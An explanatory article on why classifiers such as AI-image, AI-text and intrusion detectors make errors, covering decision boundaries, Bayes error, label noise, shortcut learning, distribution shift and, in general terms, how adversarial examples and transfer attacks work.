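# Why AI classifiers make errors, and why one attack can cause different errors in different classifiers

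## How a detector reaches a verdict and how it can be wrong

A detector is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that picks out the inputs worth flagging. Examples include spam filters and programs that look for AI-generated images, deepfakes (pictures or videos of people made or altered with AI), essays written by a language model, and break-ins on a computer network. Most modern detectors learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and all of them make mistakes. A detector can flag something harmless (a false positive, or false alarm) or pass something it should have flagged (a false negative, or miss).

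Many of these errors are accidental, but attackers cause others deliberately. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that researchers had shown by 2004 how to evade simple learned spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for evading neural networks. Accidental and deliberate errors arise through the same process, so an explanation of either has to begin with how a classifier turns an input into a verdict.

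### From picture to verdict

Suppose a photography competition bars AI-generated pictures and runs every entry through a detector. An image generator made one of the entries, a picture of a harbour at dusk, but the organisers do not know this.

A computer stores the picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image has a height, a width and three colour channels, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and in an ordinary 8-bit image each value runs from 0 to 255. The harbour picture is 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, which makes 18 million values. The detector accepts only one size, so the software first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, leaving 150,528 values, and rescales those to a standard range. 224 by 224 is a common input size, and Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) used it for most of the 60 detectors they trained and attacked in *What Makes Adversarial Examples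 Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* Shrinking loses information, so if the only trace of the generator was in the finest detail, it never reaches the detector. For text, an AI detector typically splits an essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary.

Next, a neural network turns the 150,528 values into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between, and it learns which features to compute during training. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) adapted CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used image network that produces 768 features, to spot AI-generated art. The competition's detector has only three features, so that the arithmetic fits on one line. For the harbour picture they are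 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. Real features seldom have meanings as tidy as "unnaturally smooth texture" or "camera sensor noise".

The detector then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. With weights of 2.0, −3.0 and 1.0 and a constant of −0.3, the harbour picture gets

2.0 × 0.9 − 3.0 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8.

This is the raw score, or logit. A function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a raw score z, maps it to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.69. The organisers have set the threshold at 0.5, so the detector correctly flags the picture. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a working detector of AI-generated images with the same structure: a fixed network for the features, one weighted sum, a sigmoid and a cut-off at 0.5.

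A score of 0.69 can be read as a 69% chance that the picture is AI-generated only if the detector was trained well. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on spam filters, warns against mistaking the score for the truth. The verdict also depends on the threshold, which people choose. If the organisers had set it at 0.8, the same picture would have passed.

### Training and the gradient

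The weights come from training on pictures that somebody has labelled with the right answer. A loss function turns each picture's score into a penalty. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the penalty for an AI-generated picture is minus the natural logarithm of its score. Suppose the harbour picture had been a training example labelled "AI-generated". Its score of 0.69 would give a penalty of 0.37, whereas a score of 0.99 would give 0.01. The training software works out which way to move each weight to lower the penalty, then moves them all a little. One rather large step would change the three weights to about 2.14, −2.94 and 1.08 and the constant to −0.14, raising the picture's score to 0.76.

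Training repeats such steps many times over thousands of examples. Mamede and colleagues went through their training images 51 times, adjusting the whole network. Lee and colleagues fitted only the final weights and the constant. Both methods fit the detector to the labelled examples, but neither guarantees correct verdicts on pictures unlike those examples or on examples with wrong labels.

The same calculus can show how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. The gradient of the score with respect to the input lists this rate of change for every input value. (The raw score is simplest to use here, since the sigmoid only stretches or squeezes the scale.) For the three features, the gradient is the list of weights, so raising the second feature by 0.1 lowers the raw score by 0.3. For the picture itself, the software has to trace each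 pixel's influence through every layer of the network, and the gradient has 150,528 entries. The entry for one green value might be +0.00001, which means that raising that value from 120 to 121 raises the raw score by 0.00001. The next entry might be −0.00003.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early work on visualising what image classifiers respond to, treats the size of each entry as a measure of influence. The largest entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The paper used them to find where in a photograph the object sits. The list is also useful to an attacker because it shows whether to raise or lower each value. It is a guide only to small changes, because the entries are different once the picture has changed a good deal.

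### The decision boundary and the margin

The combinations of the three features that score exactly 0.5 form a flat plane. The detector flags inputs on one side of the plane and passes those on the other. This plane is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. The space of all possible pictures, which has 150,528 dimensions, also contains a decision boundary, but that one is a curved surface that nobody can draw. For networks with several classes, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which the boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which the two classes have equal raw scores.

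There are two ways to measure how far the harbour picture is from the boundary, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the gap between the raw score and the threshold. Mamede and colleagues compute it by converting both the score and the threshold back to the raw scale and subtracting, so that zero always marks the boundary. The harbour picture's gap is 0.8 with the threshold at 0.5, and −0.59 with the threshold at 0.8. The second is a distance in the input, which is the size of the smallest change that would alter the verdict. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of work on how fast a network's output can change, calls this distance the input margin and calls the gap in scores the class margin or logit margin. Here, "margin" alone means the input margin.

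For a flat boundary, the margin equals the gap in raw score divided by the length of the gradient. For the harbour picture's features, that is 0.8/√(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 0.21. For a curved boundary, the formula is only an approximation. In either case, a picture can have a high score and still lie close to the boundary if the score changes steeply around it.

Ordinary images lie close to the boundary between classes. Paiton and colleagues took 100 small photographs that their networks had classified correctly and searched for the shortest change that would cause an error. Then they looked for the next shortest change at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. For a network with ordinary training, the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. The search finds upper limits on the distance, so the boundary may be even closer. These networks sorted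 images into ten classes, such as deer, dogs and horses, but a detector built from the same kind of network has the same kind of boundary.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Now let the competition receive 1,000 entries, of which 100 are AI-generated. Any verdict on any entry falls into one of four cells.

| | AI-generated entry (100) | Genuine photograph (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive: 80 | False positive (false alarm): 45 |
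| Detector passes it | False negative (miss): 20 | True negative: 855 |

Three rates summarise the table. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The false negative rate is the share of inputs deserving a flag that it misses (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that deserved the flag (80 of 125, or 64%). Precision matters most to an entrant whose photograph the detector has flagged. In this competition, 36% of flagged photographs are genuine, even though the detector flags only 5% of genuine photographs. Unlike the other two rates, precision also depends on how many of the entries are AI-generated.

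People most readily quote accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is (80 + 855)/1,000, or 93.5%. Suppose a rival detector flags only 35 of the AI-generated entries and no genuine photographs. It also makes 65 errors, so its accuracy is the same, but it misses nearly two thirds of the AI-generated entries. A program that passed every entry would be 90% accurate. In a more extreme example from Google, the class to be flagged makes up 1% of inputs, so a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless.

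Detectors with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. Lee and colleagues compared several detectors on AIGIBench, a benchmark of real and AI-generated images. Two of them, UniFD and C2P-CLIP, had almost the same accuracy, at 72.5% and 71.8%. UniFD flagged 26.7% of the real images and missed 28.5% of the fakes, while C2P-CLIP flagged only 6.2% of the real images but missed 50.2% of the fakes. CNNDetection, an older detector, flagged only 1.8% of the real images but missed 88.4% of the fakes. Users therefore need both error rates, not just overall accuracy, to judge a detector or to tell which error an attack causes.

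### What an attacker knows and may change

An attacker can cause errors deliberately by tampering with the training data or with the input to a finished detector. What follows covers only the second method, which produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's inner workings, including its weights, and can compute its gradient, while in a black-box attack the attacker lacks this access. Definitions differ on what access a black-box attacker does have. Vassilev and colleagues include attackers who can submit inputs and see the verdicts or scores, and they report that recent techniques of this kind often need fewer than 1,000 queries. Mamede and colleagues allow no contact with the target while the attack is being built, so their attacker needs a surrogate, another model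 that stands in for the target. For example, a cheating entrant might download a public detector, alter the harbour picture until that detector passes it, and submit the result to the competition. If the competition's detector also passes it, the attack has transferred.

The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make. Mamede and colleagues set theirs at 8/255 of the brightness range for each value, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. They calculate the attack success rate only from images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so that errors the detector was already making don't count as successes. If the competition's 80 correctly flagged fakes all came back altered and 60 of them passed, the attack success rate would be 75%. Such budgets suit images, where every value can change slightly, but they work poorly for text, because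 a word can't be changed by 3%, and for network traffic, where many changes would produce data that no real connection could send. Attackers outside the laboratory also don't keep to these budgets. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which attackers had evaded by cropping, masking or blurring their images.

Attacks of this kind raise two separate questions. The first is why one technique can cause both false alarms and misses, which depends on whether the attacker raises or lowers a single detector's score. The cheating entrant wants to lower the harbour picture's score, but a malicious rival might want to raise the score of somebody's genuine photograph until the detector flags it. The second question is why a change built on one detector can also fool another, with different weights, that the attacker has never examined. To answer that, we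 need to know what separately trained detectors have in common. Answering one question does not settle the other, and the evidence often bears on only one of them. Mamede and colleagues, for instance, measured transfer across thousands of pairs of detectors, but every attack they ran tried to make a manipulated image pass as authentic. Their results therefore don't show whether false alarms transfer as readily as misses.

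## Ambiguous inputs, wrong labels and too little data

Without any tampering, the competition's detector flagged 45 genuine photographs as AI-generated and missed 20 AI-generated ones. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because the shrunken pictures no longer hold enough information to tell the two kinds apart. Others may come from wrong labels in the training data, too few training examples, or a detector too simple for the task. The cause matters because more training pictures won't fix errors that come from information lost when the pictures were shrunk.

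### The lowest possible error

Suppose a detector can't distinguish between the pictures in a group, and 70% of them are AI-generated. It has to give them all the same verdict, so its best option is to flag them all, which is wrong for 30% of them. In general, if p is the true probability that an input belongs to the class the classifier should flag, the best verdict is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach with the information in the input.

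Suppose a detector receives one measurement per picture. Genuine and AI-generated pictures are equally common, and their measurements follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. A picture measuring 2 has a 98% probability of being AI-generated, one measuring 0.5 has a 73% probability, and one measuring 0 is equally likely to be either. The detector therefore makes the fewest errors if it labels pictures above 0 as AI-generated and those below 0 as genuine. An AI-generated picture is mislabelled when it measures more than one standard deviation below its centre, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, genuine pictures are mislabelled equally often, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. It would be 2.3% if the centres were at −2 and +2.

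Only better measurements can lower this floor. Averaging four independent measurements of the original kind halves the spread, which reduces errors as much as moving the centres out to −2 and +2. The competition could examine full-size files, or ask entrants for the camera's raw data. But repeated measurements help only if their errors are independent, and no measurement helps if the generator left no trace.

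A longer passage gives a text classifier more evidence. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set each of nine AI-text detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. When they cut the texts to 50 words, the share of machine texts caught by Fast-DetectGPT fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars, another of the detectors, was stable at every length, so the missing words cannot fully explain Fast-DetectGPT's losses. A detector's error rate gives only an upper limit on the Bayes error, since a better detector may exist.

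The floor also depends on how common the flagged class is. It cannot exceed the rarer class's share of the inputs, because a program that always answers with the more common class has an error rate equal to that share. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimated a floor for each label in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments sorted by emotion. The estimates ranged from 0.3% for grief, which is rare, to 21.8% for "neutral", which is common and ambiguous. A rare class can therefore have a low floor even if it is hard to recognise.

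### Estimating the floor

Nobody knows p for actual pictures, but one can estimate it by asking many people to label the same picture. The share who say "AI-generated" is called a soft label. In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study a way to estimate the lowest achievable error rate, which is to use each soft label as p and average min(p, 1 − p) over all the pictures. If the soft labels were exact, an estimate from 10,000 of them would be within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

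Having few labellers biases the estimate downwards. If a picture's true p is 0.5 and two people label it, they agree half the time, and the picture then contributes 0 instead of 0.5. Ushio and colleagues proved a much tighter limit on this bias. For 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, the new limit is 0.28 percentage points, and the earlier one was 55.7.

Yet the estimate was too high for those same photographs. They are the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection, which the researchers divided into animals and everything else. A neural network had misclassified only 0.05% of them, about five images, and the estimated "lowest possible" error was larger. Having too few labellers can't explain this, because it lowers the estimate. The estimate was too high because the people who supplied the soft labels had a harder task, which gave them real doubts. They saw versions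 of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas CIFAR-10's own labels originated in web searches for full-size pictures.

Ushio and colleagues correct the soft labels with isotonic calibration. They sort the images by soft label, then replace the soft labels with the never-decreasing sequence of values that best fits the dataset's yes-or-no labels. This works if the labellers put the images in the right order of probability, even if they were too hesitant throughout. The corrected labels gave a far more plausible estimate of the error floor for CIFAR-10. Calibration in the usual sense, where inputs scored 0.7 turn out positive 70% of the time, does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, a constant soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated error floor of 50% when the true floor is zero.

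A classifier can also beat a correct estimate of the Bayes limit by luck. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a set of test problems with exactly known probabilities, distinguishes a classifier's expected accuracy, which cannot exceed the Bayes limit, from its accuracy on one sample of outcomes, which can. If the lowest achievable error rate is 2.3%, an ideal classifier makes an average of 11.5 errors on 500 inputs, but making only eight on one sample would not be unusual.

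### How wrong labels move the boundary

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used for training or testing. Let a be the share of true positives (here, AI-generated pictures) that carry the label "genuine", and b the share of genuine pictures that carry the label "AI-generated". An input with true probability p gets the positive label either because it is positive and kept its label, with probability p(1 − a), or because it is negative and received the wrong one, with probability (1 − p)b. The sum is

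noisy probability = (1 − a − b)p + b.

A detector that learns perfectly from noisy labels learns this noisy probability. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0, perhaps because the people who built the training set failed to recognise 30% of the AI-generated pictures. The noisy probability is then 0.7p, which reaches 0.5 only when p is about 0.71. The detector therefore passes every input with p between 0.5 and 0.71, although each is more likely AI-generated than not. The table applies the formula to the earlier example with centres at −1 and +1.

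| Wrong labels in training | True p at which the detector starts to flag | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 30% of AI-generated pictures | 0.71 | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| 30% of genuine pictures | 0.29 | 7.2% | 29.4% |
| 20% of each | 0.50 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Balanced noise doesn't move the boundary as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but it narrows the range of scores. With 20% of each class mislabelled, scores run only from 0.2 to 0.8, so organisers who set a threshold above 0.8 to avoid flagging innocent entrants would flag nothing.

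Label noise also misleads people who set a detector's threshold by measuring its errors. If some of the test pictures labelled genuine are AI-generated, the detector's correct flags on them count as false alarms. The organisers then raise the threshold to reduce these apparent false alarms, and the detector misses more AI-generated pictures. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an earlier proof that ignoring label noise has this effect, making control of one type of error needlessly strict and increasing the other.

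People mislabel difficult pictures more often than easy ones, but the formula assumes that every picture in a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, imitated this human tendency by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. Lowering the contrast of a photograph of a dog, for example, removed its fur and snout and left a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed on such data in ways they did not when unreliable labellers produced the same amount of noise. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

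### How wrong labels distort reported accuracy

Wrong labels in a test set can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a detector is wrong on 5% of inputs, and 10% of the test labels are wrong independently of its errors, it will disagree with the labels on 14% of inputs. If it has learned the same mistakes that are in the labels, the test will count those mistakes as correct.

The second case seems to have happened with RVL-CDIP, the usual test for software that sorts scanned documents into types. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. The best reported model disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of test documents. If the test portion has the same share of wrong labels as the whole, that model is right on at most 90.7% of test documents, not the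 reported 98.8%. A model can learn particular mistakes from copies, and 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a similar problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. They raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, gained only 0.05 points. EVA-02 had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its classes. On single-object images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%, though EVA-02 was far more accurate where the original label was right.

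Test sets made of "hard" examples are especially prone to label errors. Their builders often keep the images that existing classifiers get wrong, but a correct answer also counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet images and used the new labels to check the images that all 66 got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images by Guo's count. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image that the builder of a hard test wants.

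Data for security detectors has such errors too. In DetectRL, a collection for testing AI-text detectors, Shill and Nandi found that two ready-made subsets mixed up human and machine text in about a third of the human records, so they used the raw data instead. CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of network traffic that includes attacks, contained systematic errors in its labels and in how its makers had grouped packets into connections. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these errors substantially changed reported detection performance. When *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested detectors on a corrected version, every measure improved. The correction fixed more than labels, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

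### Relabelling

Rechecking labels doesn't always make them more accurate. Guo compared two independent human relabellings of ImageNet and found only 86% agreement on whether each image's original label was right. One relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 11.1%, the other at 15.7%.

Volkov and colleagues trained their own labellers and wrote guidelines in advance, expecting that to be enough. But they kept finding unclear cases, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and had to revise their definitions partway through. In an earlier study of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the group's labellers, the labellers accepted the model's answer about half the time. The researchers concluded that labelling on this scale can't be finished in one pass, and that people and models together do better than either alone.

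Software can flag examples that may be mislabelled, so that people don't have to check every label. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked a network's uncertainty about each medical image during training. Uncertainty fell steadily for most correctly labelled images, but stayed high for mislabelled images and for some that were correctly labelled but difficult. To tell these two groups apart, the researchers counted uncertainty as positive when the network's top prediction matched the label and negative when it didn't, then added it up over the whole of training. Mislabelled images ended up with strongly negative totals, while for difficult images the early disagreements and later agreements partly cancelled out. This method separates the groups better than uncertainty alone, but any cut-off risks discarding some correctly labelled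 examples near the boundary between classes, which are the most useful ones for training a classifier.

Sometimes no label is right, as when a person drafts an essay and a language model rewrites half of it. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) argues that labels in AI-text detection are usually inexact, not wrong, and found that two standard methods for handling wrong labels were poorly suited to the task.

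### Correcting for noise during training

If a and b are known, training can allow for them without changing any label. The usual method, forward correction, converts the detector's score s into (1 − a − b)s + b, the probability that a picture with that score is labelled positive. It then computes the penalty from that probability. With unlimited data, the average penalty is lowest when s equals the true p, so the noise no longer moves the boundary.

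The noise rates a and b are difficult to find. Suppose that 70% of a group of near-identical pictures carry the label "AI-generated". All of the pictures might be AI-generated, with a = 0.3, or only 70% might be, with every label correct. The data would look the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, noisy data alone are not enough to tell such cases apart. Their method recovers the noise rates, but only by assuming a particular mathematical relation between the two classes, so its answers depend on that assumption.

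Noise correction can fail even when the noise rates are known exactly, although many researchers blamed its poor record on bad estimates of those rates. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) tested correction with the exact rates. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until it was no better than with no correction.

They attribute this to flexible networks memorising a finite training set. Take an AI-generated picture mislabelled "genuine", with a = 0.3 and b = 0. If the picture's score is s, the corrected probability of the label "genuine" is 1 − 0.7s. A score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.43 and a score of 0 gives no penalty, so training on this picture alone pushes its score to 0, just as it would without the correction. Correctly labelled pictures with similar features can keep the score above 0, but only if the network has to treat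 similar pictures alike. A network with enough adjustable numbers can fit each picture separately, and then the correction doesn't help. Feng and colleagues also prove that noisy labels carry less information about the truth than clean ones, and no formula can recover what is lost. Collecting several labels for each image did help: accuracy rose steadily as they went from one label per image to ten.

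The detector can partly correct for label noise without knowing a or b by flagging when the learned probability exceeds the share of positive labels in the data, rather than one half. With a = 0.3, b = 0 and equally common classes, that share is 35%, and 0.7p exceeds 0.35 exactly when p exceeds 0.5. This rule minimises the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that label noise doesn't change which classifier is best by this measure. When the flagged class is rare, though, the rule produces many false alarms. In the competition, where 10% of entries are AI-generated, it would flag any picture with p above 0.1.

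### Too simple, too flexible or too little data

Even a detector trained on perfect labels will usually have an error rate above the Bayes error. The excess has two parts. Approximation error is the difference between the Bayes error and the error rate of the best possible detector of the chosen type. Estimation error is the difference between that detector's error rate and the error rate of the one that training produced from limited data.

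Approximation error occurs when a detector is too simple. Suppose a detector sees equal numbers of genuine photographs and AI-generated pictures, and classifies them by a noise measurement. The genuine photographs are centred at 0, while half the AI-generated pictures are too smooth, centred at −3, and half are too grainy, centred at +3, all with a spread of 1. A detector that flags everything outside a middle range is wrong 9.3% of the time at best. A detector with a single cut-off can catch only the smooth pictures or only the grainy ones, so it is wrong at least 29.6% of the time. More training data will not lower that minimum, but a more flexible detector will, as will an additional feature such as the measurement's distance from 0.

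Estimation error has the opposite remedy. A detector with one cut-off has only one number to learn, so a few examples are enough. In the earlier example with centres at −1 and +1, placing the cut-off halfway between the averages of five pictures from each class typically gives an error rate about one percentage point higher than the best cut-off would. A large network has millions of numbers to learn, and many combinations of values fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs.

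Feng and colleagues' results show the trade-off. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10 with noise correction, both starting from a network that had already learned general image features without labels. They froze those features in one classifier and trained only its final layer, but trained every layer of the other. With 20% label noise, the fully trained classifier was more accurate (95.6% against 88.1%). With 80% noise, the frozen one was more accurate (85.6% against 78.5%) because it had less capacity to memorise wrong labels. Freezing the features doesn't always help with noisy labels, though. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, the frozen classifier reached only 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for a network trained without noise correction and 72.2% for the fully trained classifier.

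More data directly reduces estimation error, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) describes a common pattern in which a large enough model's loss on test images falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples. If the loss is proportional to that number raised to the power −0.25, halving the loss takes sixteen times as many examples. For rare classes, even a hundred examples may be hard to find. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed duplicates and contradictory records from the corrected CIC-IDS2017, which left 1.4 million harmless connections but only 104 web attacks. The test set contained 32 of those attacks, so each one changed the measured detection rate for web attacks by about three percentage points.

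More data also cannot lower the Bayes error. If 30% of AI-generated pictures are mislabelled in every new batch, more data will only bring the detector closer to the wrong cut of 0.71. Sometimes extra data stops helping after a point. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) trained a deepfake detector on real images and on artificial fakes made from them. Its ability to rank fakes above real images improved with the number of real images up to about 5,000, then levelled off.

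Adding training data can even make a classifier worse. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a system for detecting several kinds of fake image, started with 2.3 million training images of manipulated faces. Adding about 14 million from a single deepfake collection lowered its score on deepfakes by 4.9%. The paper attributes such results to the balance and quality of the data and to how well its sources complement one another, since a detector can learn cues that hold only in one collection.

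## Misleading cues and changed conditions

A detector trained on plenty of correctly labelled data can still fail in use, because some of what it learned may hold only in that data. Suppose the genuine photographs in the competition detector's training set came from a camera club's website, which puts a thin border around most uploads. The border then predicts the label "genuine" in the training data, although anyone can add a border to any image. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, and its link with the label is called a spurious correlation.

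### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose 95% of the genuine photographs in a detector's training set have a border and 95% of the AI-generated pictures don't. A detector that judges by the border alone is wrong on 5% of the training pictures and 5% of test pictures from the same sources, so testing doesn't reveal the problem. The detector is then used in a competition where half of all entrants add borders, whether or not they used AI. It now flags half of the genuine photographs and misses half of the AI-generated pictures, an error rate of 50%.

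A genuine cue doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the detector also measures a noise pattern that image generators leave, and that this gives the right answer for 90% of pictures, both in training and in use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that if the two cues err independently, training on unlimited data gives each a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the share of training pictures on which the cue is right. The border gets a weight of 2.9 and the noise pattern 2.2. Whenever they disagree, the verdict follows the border, so the error rate in use is still 50%, although the noise pattern alone would give 10%. This weighting is the best possible rule for the training data. The loss function depends only on scores and labels, so it doesn't distinguish a border from a trace of the generator.

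If both cues predicted the label correctly on every training picture, the weights would depend on the size of each feature's values, so a prominent border would still outweigh a faint noise pattern.

Alavi also tested several shortcuts at once by adding four marks to small photographs of cats and dogs: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. The trained network was right on 99.2% of test pictures where the marks agreed with the label as often as in training, but it misclassified every picture where all four marks pointed to the wrong animal. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore 0%. This measure is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test pictures are sorted by which cues agree with the label.

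Medical images can contain unintended shortcuts. For *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used tissue images from two hospitals whose equipment gave the images different colour casts. They selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network trained on most of these images was 99.0% accurate on the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, it was 55.3% accurate overall and 9.2% accurate in the worst of these four groups. The researchers deliberately made the imbalance extreme, but a milder one could easily arise if one hospital mostly screened healthy people and the other treated cancer.

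### Testing whether a classifier uses a cue

A classifier may not use a cue even when that cue predicts the label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested text classifiers by editing suspected cues out of the text and measuring how the predictions changed. In their main task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither.

A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty programs, and kept patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. They selected ten patterns from 625 candidates. A second language model rewrote sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and a third model checked the rewrites. People examined 100 accepted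 rewrites and found that the correct answer was unchanged in 94.

BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger initial training, relied on six. Shared words had the largest effect. When the rewrites reduced the overlap between the two sentences, the predicted probability of "implies" fell by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negations such as "not" and "never" from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. These are upper estimates of each pattern's effect, because one rewrite often removed several patterns. The test did not show that either network relied on the pattern most strongly correlated with a label, so ranking the patterns by correlation would have wrongly put that one first.

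The same procedure found no reliance on any of 13 patterns in film reviews, such as the use of words like "superb". This was a useful check because the rewrites kept each reviewer's opinion and changed only the words that expressed it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. The inputs can change while the correct label for each input stays the same. The base rate, the share of inputs that belong to the flagged class, can change while each class looks the same. The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input now needs a different label. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work that calls this last change concept drift when it happens over time.

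| What changes | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs | New phones smooth their photographs | More false alarms |
| Inputs that deserve a flag | A new generator leaves different traces | More misses |
| Base rate | AI-generated entries fall from 10% to 1% | Same two error rates, but precision falls from 64% to 14% |
| Relation between input and label | The competition starts to allow AI sharpening | More false alarms (a stricter rule would cause misses) |

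These kinds of change overlap. New phones change both the inputs and what a smooth texture implies about a picture's origin. Shortcuts often fail because the proportions of groups in the data change. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines subpopulation shift as a change in these proportions while the inputs and labels within each group stay the same. For example, AI-generated pictures with borders were rare in training but are common in the competition.

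### Detectors on newer or different material

New image generators mainly cause detectors to miss AI-generated pictures. Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors of AI-generated art on pictures from older generators and tested them on 10,000 from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They derived the text prompts from human artworks so that subjects and styles would match and any decline in accuracy would come mostly from the new generator. The detectors classified many of the new pictures as human work but still raised few false alarms. Someone passing off AI art as human work can therefore evade a detector by using newer software, without knowing anything about the detector.

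Some detectors lose more accuracy than others on images from newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, a 2026 comparison across 33 generators, the accuracy of the detector B-Free fell from 98.9% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 72.1% on images from the newer GPT-Image-2. DeFake's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.3%, which made it the more accurate of the two on GPT-Image-2.

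Fakes that circulate online are even harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images documented by news outlets, fact-checkers and the images' creators, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detector with the best record on eight earlier benchmarks averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on them (the mean of its accuracy on fakes and on genuine photographs), but 60.6% on this collection. It missed 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the genuine photographs. Lowering its threshold for calling an image fake would not restore its earlier performance, because all ten detectors of its type had also become worse at ranking fakes above genuine photographs. Newer generators explain only part of the decline, since the collection also contains compressed copies and small edits. For 17 of 20 edited photographs,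 most of the 24 systems tested accepted both the edited version and the original as genuine.

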